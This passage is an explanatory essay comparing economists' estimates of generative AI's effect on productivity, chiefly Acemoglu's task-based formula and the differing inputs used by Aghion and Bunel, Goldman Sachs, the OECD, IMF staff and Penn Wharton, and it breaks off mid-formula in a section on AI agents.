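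McKinsey's estimate of the eventual gain was similar to Goldman's, though its annual growth figures were much lower. It put the total benefits of generative AI at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year, close to Goldman's $7 trillion. McKinsey's 0.1 to 0.6 points of growth a year would raise output by 2 to 11 percent over 17 years, a range that includes Goldman's 7 percent. The main difference is that McKinsey included the years of slow adoption, which Goldman left out.

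| Estimate | Region | Gain in the level of labour productivity after ten years | Start of the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | United States | 16% | Wide adoption |
| Baily and colleagues | United States | 30%, or 18% without faster innovation | Not specified |
| McKinsey | World | 1 to 6% | 2023 |

### Who made the estimates

Many of the new authors worked for organisations with a stake in AI. Three of the four who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, had helped develop the J-curve theory. Goldman Sachs advises investors, and McKinsey advises companies on new technology. In an interview, Krugman (2025), *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Brynjolfsson said he had founded a company to help firms reorganise around new technology.

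These interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they do not explain why the results differ. McKinsey had as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as anyone, yet it gave the lowest annual figure. OpenAI's researchers did not forecast growth or predict how fast firms would adopt the technology.

The estimates were also not independent, which is a more serious problem. Baily and colleagues called Goldman's 7 percent reasonable and cited OpenAI's exposure scores, so their agreement with Goldman is weaker evidence than a separate measurement would be. In 2024, Acemoglu used the same scores to produce an estimate many times smaller than Goldman's.

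### Krugman and the question of timing

The economist Paul Krugman argued in a New York Times column at the end of March 2023 that the gains would come late, and that ChatGPT and its successors were "probably an economic story for the 2030s". The Oman Observer reprinted the column as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly*. Like the J-curve theorists, Krugman pointed to the slow electrification of factories, which the historian Paul David's 1990 paper had compared with the spread of computers. Taylor (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT* that Krugman thought current language models should not greatly change economic projections even for the next decade.

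In an October column, which the Oman Observer published as *Will AI transform the economy, and if so, how?*, Krugman called Goldman's estimate of a total gain of about 15 percent over a decade plausible. The computer boom of 1995 to 2005 had left productivity about 12 percent above its earlier trend, and he thought AI was arguably the more profound innovation. This is consistent with his earlier column if Goldman's decade starts in the 2030s, which is possible because that decade begins only once AI is widely adopted. In the October column, however, he discussed what the estimate would mean for government debt over the next ten years, as if the gains were about to begin.

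Baily and colleagues expected shorter delays than in the past. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft and Google were adding similar tools to software that office workers already had. This is good evidence that people would try AI quickly, but weaker evidence that productivity would rise quickly, because factory owners had electric motors long before they reorganised their factories around them.

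Later events have supported Krugman's distinction between use and economic effect. Krugman wrote in *Technology and Social Change* (June 2026) that AI may have spread faster than any earlier major technology, but that its effect on productivity was still unclear. This does not refute the Goldman estimate, which had no start date.

Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in the 2020s would significantly exceed the Congressional Budget Office's projections. He was ahead in early 2026, but much of the pickup in growth came before firms used generative AI widely, so he could win the bet even if AI contributed little.

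## Acemoglu's task formula and the tenfold disagreement over its inputs

The 2023 estimates combined exposure scores with loose assumptions about how much time AI would save. In April 2024, Daron Acemoglu put the same scores into a formula with four inputs, took each input from published research, and calculated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1 percent over ten years. Two months later, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got almost 7 percent. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers used a handful of studies.

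### Hulten's theorem

The formula relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the saving times that activity's share of output. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of firms' total costs, and software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources, and it can use the resources it saves to produce about 0.5 percent more.

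The rule works without any information about how firms respond to the lower cost. They may order more bookkeeping, but after a small price cut the extra work is worth only slightly more than it costs, so it adds little to output. After a large price cut the response matters a great deal, and it depends on the elasticity of substitution between bookkeeping and other inputs:

| Fall in the cost of bookkeeping | Gain by Hulten's rule | Elasticity of one half | Elasticity of one | Elasticity of two |
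|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 7% | 12% | 45% |

The theorem also assumes competitive markets, in which the amount firms spend on an activity reflects what it contributes to output.

### The four inputs

Acemoglu published the final version of his paper as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). His formula is

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

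The first two inputs give the share of the economy that AI affects, and the last two give the average saving within that share. Out of every $1,000 of output, tasks that AI could perform or speed up account for 20 percent, or $200. Firms would profit from using AI in 23 percent of that work, or $46. Wages make up 53.5 percent of the $46, or $24.61. AI saves 27 percent of those wages, which is $6.64, or 0.66 percent of the original $1,000.

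Acemoglu takes the exposed share from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues. His figure of about 20 percent is a share of output. If he used the 47 percent of tasks that the study's human raters counted as exposed when they included added software, his total would be 1.6 percent.

The profitable share comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. They chose that field because it had better information on costs. For example, a small bakery could use a camera to check its ingredients, but the system might cost more than the few minutes of wages it saved. The study found that, at costs at the time, American firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of vision tasks. Acemoglu assumed that the same share would apply to AI in general.

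Acemoglu estimated the labour cost saving by averaging a 40 percent gain in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and a 14 percent gain in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's call centre study. He left out Peng and colleagues' programming experiment, which found a 55.8 percent gain, because its task was too narrow.

The labour share is the part of the value of exposed work that goes to wages. The first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a total of 0.71 percent. A change in the labour share probably explains the revision. Aghion and Bunel give Acemoglu's value as 0.57, which produces 0.71 percent with the other inputs unchanged.

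Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, in which an action leads directly to a result and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder to learn, because the right answer depends on many details of the case. Allowing for hard tasks reduced his estimate by a fifth, to less than 0.53 percent. This would happen, for example, if a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a fifth as much on it as on the rest.

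GDP would rise by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh reports that Acemoglu considered a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent over the decade realistic and 1.8 percent the maximum.

### Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Aghion and Bunel multiplied 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 to get 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center lists the two papers' inputs side by side, with the ratios between them. The last column here shows what Acemoglu's total would be if he had replaced only that row's input with Aghion and Bunel's.

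| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 | |

The exposed share accounts for nearly half of the gap and the profitable share for another third, measured on a logarithmic scale because the formula multiplies its inputs.

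The higher exposed share also has the weakest evidence. Aghion and Bunel took 60 percent from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which rated occupations by the abilities they require. Such a rating counts all the work in an exposed occupation, including tasks AI cannot do. Gmyrek and colleagues scored individual tasks and found 18.5 percent exposed in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that the 60 percent was not a share of GDP, but assumed that the exposed share of GDP would be similar.

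Aghion and Bunel had a better case for raising the profitable share. Acemoglu's 23 percent implies that AI will be no cheaper to use in 2034 than in 2024. Svanberg and colleagues had also projected how the share would grow if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel combined that projection with an estimate by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, or more than 90 percent over a decade. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks become profitable to automate within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent. Firms must also pay staff to install the system and check its work, so 50 percent may be too high for computer vision. But AI has improved faster at language than at vision, so the share for AI in general could be higher.

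The larger labour cost saving reflects two decisions. Aghion and Bunel used the call centre's gain after three months, about 25 percent, instead of its first-month gain of 14 percent. They also included the programming experiment. The average of 25, 40 and 55.8 is 40 percent, and without programming it would be 32.5. The later call-centre figure is clearly better for a ten-year forecast. Including the programming result is more doubtful, since writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

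Combining Acemoglu's exposed share and labour share with Aghion and Bunel's values for the other two inputs gives a TFP gain of 2.1 percent over ten years, equivalent to adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. For AI with its 2024 abilities, this is probably a better estimate than either paper's.

Readers can try such combinations in an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which lets them set each input and the number of years over which the gain arrives. Its makers have added inputs from the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, and they invite researchers to send new studies. Other forecasters, including several official bodies, have also built on the formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timeline for adoption to it.

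### Electricity and computers as guides

In their other method, Aghion and Bunel ignore tasks and assume that AI will raise growth by as much as an earlier technology did. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent during the computer and internet boom of 1996–2007.

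Aghion and Bunel expected a delay of about 30 years, as with electricity. They counted from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace AI built on hand-written rules, and concluded that the gains should arrive within a few years of 2024.

With this method, Aghion and Bunel attribute the whole acceleration to one technology. They left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but Europe was still rebuilding for much of the 1920s, which probably inflates the figure of 1.3. Both accelerations were also temporary. Growth fell to 1.4 percent in Europe after 1932 and to 1.0 percent in the United States after 2007.

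The historical figures cover all the productivity gains from electricity and computers, including those from new products and from helping researchers. The task formula counts only savings on existing work, so it should give a smaller number. Yet Aghion and Bunel's two methods give similar results once both are in labour productivity terms. Either AI will save more on existing work than electricity and computers did, or the inputs they chose for the formula are too high.

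They also gave a reason to expect less from AI. In their view, the computer boom helped a few technology companies grow so dominant that they discouraged new competitors, which later slowed growth. The same thing could happen sooner with AI, because large companies already control much of the data and computing power it requires.

### What the formula assumes

Even with perfect inputs, the formula would give AI's full effect only if the cost savings are small and AI brings no new products, does not speed up invention, and stays about as capable as it was when researchers measured it.

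Acemoglu's formula is an approximation that works when savings are small. His inputs amount to a 14 percent saving on 4.6 percent of the economy. With an elasticity of one, the exact gain would be 0.72 percent instead of 0.66, and Aghion and Bunel's would be about 8 percent instead of 6.8, so the approximation explains almost none of the gap between them. It would fail if AI did large amounts of work at almost no cost, as in the bookkeeping example with a 90 percent saving. Even then the gain could be modest, because explosive growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated, as Moll and Imas (2026) point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* If the money saved goes to personal care or scarce land instead, Baumol's cost disease limits growth.

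Acemoglu left new tasks and products out of his estimate, although his earlier model with Restrepo gave new tasks a central role in raising wages. One reason was that nobody can name the new tasks. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks where people's new tasks will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet". His other reason was that some new products could be harmful, such as software that manipulates people online. He calculated that such products might raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent.

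A forecast of output should include new products even if they might be harmful, though the possible harm is a good reason to lower an estimate of welfare. By Acemoglu's figures, the harmful products alone would add more to GDP than all the savings on existing tasks. Useful new tasks could add as much to GDP. If 5 percent of the economy moved into new work that was 20 percent more productive, output would rise by 1 percent.

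Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* that Acemoglu got his low result by leaving out important parts of his own model more or less arbitrarily. This criticism is too harsh on new tasks, since there was no data on them in 2024, but it is right that the formula measures only part of AI's effect. Acemoglu now stresses the missing part. Fortune (2026) reported in June his view that the larger gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. He compared this to podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news.

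Acemoglu also left out improvements to work that machines already do, such as automated quality control, arguing that generative AI mostly affects other tasks. Critics reply that the same techniques already improve robots and fraud detection. The omission has a limited effect within the tasks he counted. If AI saved 27 percent of all costs in those tasks, instead of 27 percent of wages alone, his total would rise from 0.66 to 1.2 percent.

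Acemoglu's estimate leaves out faster invention. He considered large scientific advances from AI unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also left this effect out, noting that an AI system can propose millions of new materials but scientists must still test them in laboratories.

A small effect on research would change Acemoglu's result. Suppose AI makes researchers 20 percent more productive, and this raises TFP growth from 1 to 1.2 percent a year. Even if the new ideas take five years to reach the market, they add 1 percent to TFP after ten years, more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. His premise that AI will not speed up research in that time is weaker now than it was in 2024. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years, but they think the explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun.

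**Unchanged AI.** Acemoglu's exposure scores and cost savings both come from studies of language models from 2023 or earlier. He defends his estimate mostly by arguing that adoption will be slow. Large companies in a few industries do most of the investing in AI, while small and medium-sized firms do many of the tasks it could help with. Firms must also reorganise, and automation pays only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker. These are good reasons to expect slow adoption, but not to expect AI to stop improving. Walsh reports that Acemoglu thought his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected more tasks or made new discoveries.

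Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that generative AI would eventually automate 25 percent of all work and raise US productivity by 9 percent (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). That productivity gain converts to a TFP gain of about 6 percent, which implies an average saving of 24 percent on each automated task. Briggs's share of affected work is more than five times Acemoglu's, but his saving per task is less than twice Acemoglu's 14 percent.

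Later evidence has also challenged the size of the saving. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's estimate with one from the AI company Anthropic. In both, AI affects work that accounts for about 18 to 20 percent of wages, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 16, mainly because Anthropic's records of actual use implied much larger time savings than the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate.

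Progress in AI affects the result strongly because it can raise several inputs at once. A model that makes fewer mistakes can do more tasks, is profitable to use for a larger share of them because it needs less checking, and saves more time on each. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the labour cost saving all doubled, Acemoglu's total would be eight times as large, or 5.3 percent.

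## Adoption rates and the lower estimates of 2024 and 2025

AI improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, yet most new estimates of its effect on growth were well below the 1.5 percentage points a year that Goldman Sachs published in 2023. The main reason is that the new studies, like Acemoglu's, multiplied exposure by an adoption share, the share of exposed tasks for which firms use AI, or would gain from using it, by a given date. Goldman's estimate did not apply this discount, because the ten-year period it covered began only once about half of businesses had adopted AI.

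### What counts as adoption

To estimate how much AI is used, forecasters rely on the share of firms that have adopted it, the share of workers who use it, the share of working hours in which they use it, or the share of tasks for which it costs less than labour. A better measure would weight every exposed task by pay and count only the part that people do with AI, but nobody collects such data for a whole economy.

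These measures produce very different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The share working at firms that had adopted language models was 54 percent.

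Firm size explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but 56.2 percent of employment, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95 percent of firms and 26.6 percent of employment. If every firm with 50 or more employees used AI, along with enough smaller firms of average size to bring the total to 18 percent of firms, adopters would employ about 77 percent of workers, still slightly below the survey's figure. It is unlikely that every firm of that size had adopted AI, so the surveys probably also differ in what they count as use. The possible causes Allen lists include the wording of the questions and how much use respondents consider worth reporting.

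A growth estimate rises or falls in direct proportion to the adoption figure used. The table shows the result of Acemoglu's formula for each survey figure, with his other inputs unchanged.

| Measure used as the adoption share | Value in late 2025 | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have adopted AI | 18% | 0.5% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | 1.2% |
| Workers at firms that use language models | 54% | 1.6% |
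| Workers at firms that use any AI | 78% | 2.3% |

The larger values overstate how much exposed work people do with AI. Someone at an adopting firm may never use it, and someone who does may use it for only a few of the tasks it could help with. Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* describes a survey in which the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. Those who used it did so on about three days a week, so about 31 percent of workers used AI on an average working day, many of them probably for only part of the day.

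### Where the 23 percent comes from

Acemoglu took his 23 percent figure from *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They identified 420 tasks that a computer vision system might do, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. These tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated what such a system would cost, and compared that with the wages it would replace.

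Most firms are too small to justify the cost. A system costs about $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Over the five-year life that the study assumes, with a 5 percent discount rate, these costs come to about $630,000 a year, not counting data and computing. A bakery with five bakers would save only $14,000 a year by automating the inspection of its ingredients, so about 45 such bakeries would have to share one system to cover its engineering costs.

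Svanberg and colleagues also tried a much cheaper version with a small engineering team and free data and computing. Its cost comes to about $160,000 a year, which 11 or 12 bakeries could cover together. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up by much of the same team, let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Both studies found that the result depends mostly on how many firms share a system:

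| Who uses one system | Pay for vision tasks worth automating, Svanberg and colleagues | The same, Li and colleagues | Acemoglu's TFP total with the Svanberg value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 23% | 10.8% | 0.7% |
| A single firm, cheap version | 49% | | 1.4% |
| All firms in an industry group | | 96.7% | |
| The whole economy | 88% | 99.6% | 2.5% |

The 23 percent is therefore an estimate for firms that each build their own system at the prices of the time, not a forecast of how much firms would use AI in ten years. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if system costs halved every year, half of vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

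### Whether it applies to language models

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends using computer vision as a guide to language models, arguing that the two are similar enough and that vision has better cost data. Both often need expensive adaptation to a particular business. One manufacturer wanted software to recognise its own industrial parts in customers' photographs, but no general model would have seen enough of those parts. Similarly, a language model needs a firm's information before it can answer questions about the firm's products.

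Firms pay for language models differently than for the systems in the study. A small bakery can use a chatbot to write a supplier contract for the price of a subscription, because millions of other customers share the cost of developing the chatbot. This arrangement is much closer to the shared systems in the table, which have values of 88 percent or more, than to a system the bakery builds itself. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models seem to carry over from one setting to another better than vision models do, and that firms often already have the text needed to adapt them. They left open how many language tasks need no adaptation.

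The study also considered only systems good enough to replace a person at a task. It therefore left out systems that are too inaccurate to replace a lawyer, for example, but can still save the lawyer an hour. Most of the time savings in Acemoglu's formula come from people who kept doing the task with AI's help.

For these reasons, 23 percent probably understates the share of exposed language tasks for which AI is worth its cost. The 88 percent figure is too high a forecast of actual use because it leaves out the cost of persuading thousands of firms to buy the same system. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any one supplier could win more than a fraction of the market.

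### The dispute inside Goldman Sachs

Analysts at Goldman Sachs disagreed about the same costs in a June 2024 report, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Technology companies and others were expected to spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global stock research, doubted that the spending would pay off, because AI was expensive and could not solve the complex problems that would justify its cost. His team had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost, which made the task exposed but not worth automating in Acemoglu's terms.

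Joseph Briggs, who forecast the 9 percent gain in US productivity, expected the cost of AI to fall, as costs have for other new technologies. Two of the bank's stock analysts, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, also thought the investment could pay off, although there was not yet an AI product that everyone needed.

Covello's example was a fair objection to using AI for that task in 2024, but a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. If computing was the whole cost and became 22 percent cheaper each year, as Svanberg and colleagues assumed, AI would match the cost of human labour after about seven years. Covello and Briggs could also both be right, because Covello was mainly asking whether investors would earn a return and Briggs was estimating output. If competition forces AI companies to sell cheaply, their customers can become more productive while investors in the AI companies lose money.

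### The OECD's adoption curves

In a 2024 OECD study, Filippucci and colleagues assumed that either 23 or 40 percent of firms would use AI after ten years, based on how quickly American firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. The lower value equals the computer vision figure but refers to a share of firms. They multiplied adoption by each industry's exposure and by a 30 percent productivity gain on the affected work.

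In the low case, AI added 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. In the high case it added 0.6, which is 2.4 times as much. Raising adoption from 23 to 40 percent accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes mostly from assuming, in the high case, that new software would let AI help with more tasks.

Even the low case is almost four times Acemoglu's estimate, although both use 23 percent. This is partly because Filippucci and colleagues treated the 30 percent as a saving of capital as well as labour, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk. That choice nearly doubles the result. They also included gains that pass between industries, such as when cheaper legal work lowers a manufacturer's costs.

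Their model also allows for Baumol's cost disease, which can reduce the total. Between 1995 and 2007, TFP in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 percent, but the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. Finance and law could also shrink as a share of the economy if AI makes them much more productive and customers want little more of either.

The OECD's 2025 study of the G7 countries used a stricter definition of adoption, counting only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions. A firm whose staff occasionally draft an email with AI would not count. In the study's projections, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, at the pace of electricity in the slow case, computers and the internet in the medium case, and mobile phones in the fast case. By 2034, it reaches 30 to 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom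 and Germany, and 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan.

Across the G7, AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the slow case and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast case. Faster adoption alone can explain why the top of the US range rose from 0.9 to 1.3, since increasing the adoption share from 40 to 60 percent would raise 0.9 to about 1.35.

### Estimates for Europe

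Antonin Bergeaud estimated AI's effect on the euro area for a 2024 European Central Bank (ECB) conference. According to Cunningham, Bergeaud used Acemoglu's formula with new exposure scores based on GPT-4's ratings of almost 17,000 tasks. The baseline estimate was that AI would add 0.35 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 3.5 percent over ten years. An ECB blog post lowered the ten-year total to allow for differences in countries' readiness for AI and in their wider productive capacity, such as transport and education. Either adjustment alone reduced it to about 3.1 percent, and both together reduced it to 2.9 percent, or 0.29 percentage points a year.

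That gain is modest compared with Europe's recent losses. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, found that output per hour in the euro area at the end of 2023 was 2.9 percent below its pre-pandemic trend. Ten years of gains from AI, converted to labour productivity, would total about 4.3 percent, so two-thirds of them would be needed to make up that shortfall.

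*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated the gains for 31 European countries. It started from the 23 percent adoption share and adjusted it for each country and industry, mainly by wages, because replacing an hour of work saves more where pay is high. The preferred scenario gave a TFP gain of 1.1 percent over five years. Luxembourg, with high wages and a large financial sector, had a projected gain of 2 percent, more than four times Romania's. If regulations halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover, Europe's total gain would be over 30 percent smaller.

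The IMF total is almost 60 percent above Acemoglu's first estimate of 0.71 percent, and because it is spread over five years instead of ten, the annual gain is about three times as large. Misch and colleagues chose the shorter period because their method holds AI's abilities and the adoption share constant, both of which they thought likely to change over ten years. This is a good reason to avoid a ten-year forecast, but it does not show that firms will reach the assumed level of adoption in five years.

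The European survey suggests that use has spread faster than these estimates imply. Its median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of working time. If the 52 percent of workers who use AI saved that much on average, the total would be about 4 percent of all working hours. The IMF's estimate of 1.1 percent would then look low, provided workers used the saved time to produce more. However, workers estimated the savings themselves, and the survey's figures do not show how much more they produced.

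In March 2026, ECB chief economist Philip Lane gave estimates of AI's effect on euro area productivity that depended heavily on adoption. According to ShareCafe, he expected AI to add at least 1.5 percentage points over ten years if it spread like earlier technologies such as the internet, and more than 4 points if at least half the economy adopted it. These ten-year totals are equivalent to about 0.15 and 0.4 points a year. Readers could easily take the Reuters headline *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) to mean a much larger annual effect.

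### Penn Wharton's two discounts

The Penn Wharton Budget Model started with 40 percent of US GDP exposed to AI, then reduced that share twice, first to account for cost and then for time. Its starting share was twice Acemoglu's, although both used scores by Eloundou and colleagues. The shares differ mainly because Penn Wharton, unlike Acemoglu, counted a task as exposed if AI could do 50 to 90 percent of it.

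It then assumed that 23 percent of the exposed work, or just under 10 percent of GDP, would be worth automating, and that labour savings would be 25 percent. Using Acemoglu's labour share, those inputs give a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent once every firm that would benefit has adopted AI. The published forecast is higher, at 1.5 percent by 2035, because in the model the savings grow toward 40 percent over the coming decades and the affected share of GDP rises to about 15 percent.

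The second discount is a timeline for adoption drawn from personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Under this timeline, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and peaks at about 0.2 in 2032. It then shrinks as fewer firms are left to adopt AI. After that, AI adds a little less than 0.04 points a year, because the industries that use it most were already growing faster than others and become a larger part of the economy.

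This timeline may be too slow. The earlier technologies took ten years from their first mass-market product to reach 40 to 50 percent of workers. Generative AI reached 41 percent three years after ChatGPT's release, according to the same survey that Penn Wharton used for its early data. Firms must also reorganise, so workers may still take many years to use AI for most of the tasks where it is profitable. But a forecast based on the older technologies probably puts too much of the gain after 2030.

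### Few forecasters lowered their own estimates

Converting the main estimates to labour productivity, with the long-run multiplier of 1.5, shows that they were less uniformly low than the published figures suggest:

| Estimate | Adoption share | Published gain | Labour productivity, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 23% of exposed tasks | 0.66% TFP over ten years | 0.1 |
| OECD 2024, United States | 23% or 40% of firms | 0.25 to 0.6 pp TFP a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
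| Bergeaud, euro area | Reduced for country readiness | 0.29 pp TFP a year | 0.4 |
| IMF staff, Europe | 23%, adjusted mainly for wages | 1.1% TFP over five years | 0.3 |
| OECD 2025, United States and United Kingdom | 30% to 60% of firms | 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Penn Wharton, United States | 23%, then a timeline | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the fall in estimates after 2023 came from new authors, since none of the forecasters in the table had published one of the large 2023 estimates. Acemoglu did revise his own estimate down slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66 percent, but the OECD economists revised theirs upward. Misch, Park and colleagues repeated their figure of 1.1 percent in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (November 2025).

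The estimates from Goldman and the IMF fell partly because their scope or method changed. Goldman's 2023 estimate was a gain of about 15 percent over ten years from wide adoption, while Briggs's 2024 estimate was 9 percent over the coming decade. At the IMF, work published in 2024 put the gain at up to 0.8 percentage points a year, based on shifts in labour and capital like those in past automation. The IMF's lower figure for Europe used a different method and covered a different region.

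In a 2024 study, the Bank for International Settlements assumed the older, higher figure of 1.5 percentage points a year from 2023. After including the effects of investment and links between industries, it projected that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after a decade, which Cunningham lists as 2.5 points of extra growth a year.

The low estimates from Acemoglu, the IMF staff and Penn Wharton are not independent either, because all three took their 23 percent adoption share from the same study of computer vision. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the share is right. If firms instead find AI worth using for half of exposed tasks, all three estimates roughly double.

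## Agents, reasoning models and the assumption of fixed technology

Forecasters who allowed for slow adoption also had to decide how much AI would be able to do by the end of the forecast period. Most used measurements from studies of AI at the time, and so made the fixed-technology assumption that AI would be able to do nothing more during the forecast period than it could when it was studied.

The assumption of fixed technology soon went out of date. Acemoglu's inputs are based on language models from 2023 or earlier. In September 2024, five months after his first draft, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AI companies then gave such models web browsers, code editors and other tools, turning them into agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

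### Where forecasts hold technology fixed

Few forecasts hold everything fixed, but most fix what AI can do:

| Forecast | What changes during the forecast period | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Nothing about AI itself | Abilities, savings and costs |
| Aghion and Bunel | Computing costs, which fall by 22% a year | Abilities and the saving per task |
| OECD 2024, high case | New software widens the range of tasks | The 30% gain on each task |
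| IMF staff, Europe | Nothing, so the forecast covers only five years | Abilities and the adoption share |
| Penn Wharton | The saving rises from 25% toward 40% | Product quality and the range of products |
| McKinsey 2023 | Technology masters more activities over time | The productivity of displaced workers |

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, assume no growth in AI's capabilities. Such forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock that changes the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Many people had published forecasts of AI's future abilities, but Cunningham knew of only two concrete forecasts of how the economy would change if AI could do all human work. One was Epoch AI's model. The other was by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who projected that GDP would triple over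 15 years.

If Cunningham is right, much of the dispute between economists and people in the AI industry is about how capable AI will become rather than about economics. Both sides could accept Acemoglu's formula and still get very different answers, because economists would base their inputs on what AI could do in 2023 and people in the industry would base theirs on what they expect it to do by 2033.

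Economists had made similar assumptions before. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of *Prediction Machines*, a book that described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions. That was a fair description of the systems that dominated the field from 2012 to 2019, which learned from labelled examples, but a poor guide to later systems, which write, program and use tools.

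Holding technology fixed lets forecasters base each input on something researchers have measured. Forecasts that allow for progress can also be badly wrong, as McKinsey's 2017 forecast of when AI would understand language was. But a forecaster who uses today's abilities for 2034 is in effect predicting that AI will not improve for ten years, and that prediction had already failed by the end of 2024.

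### More exposed tasks and cheaper systems

In the exposure scores that Acemoglu used, extra software raised the share of exposed tasks from 15 to 47 percent. Agents can do much of what that software would have done, because they can search the web, open files and run programs. So the higher figure is closer to what AI can do now, although it still leaves out most physical work.

The scoring rule requires that quality not fall. Reasoning models will meet this requirement on more tasks because they check their own arguments before answering, but how many more is unknown without scoring the list again.

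Agents could also raise the share of tasks that are profitable to automate. Acemoglu's estimate of 23 percent relies on a computer vision study in which engineering was the main expense of automating a task, and agents that write software reduce that expense.

### Handing over a whole sequence of tasks

The early experiments measured people who did one task with AI's help and then went on to the next. An agent can do the whole sequence of tasks, which changes how much time AI can save. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a monthly report: seven collecting and cleaning data, two writing, and one formatting and sending it. A chatbot that halves the writing time saves one hour, or 10 percent. An agent could do the whole report, but the analyst must still spend time explaining what is needed, checking the result, and redoing the report if it is unusable.

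If the analyst redoes failed work from the beginning, the share of time saved is

saving = p − (b + c) / T

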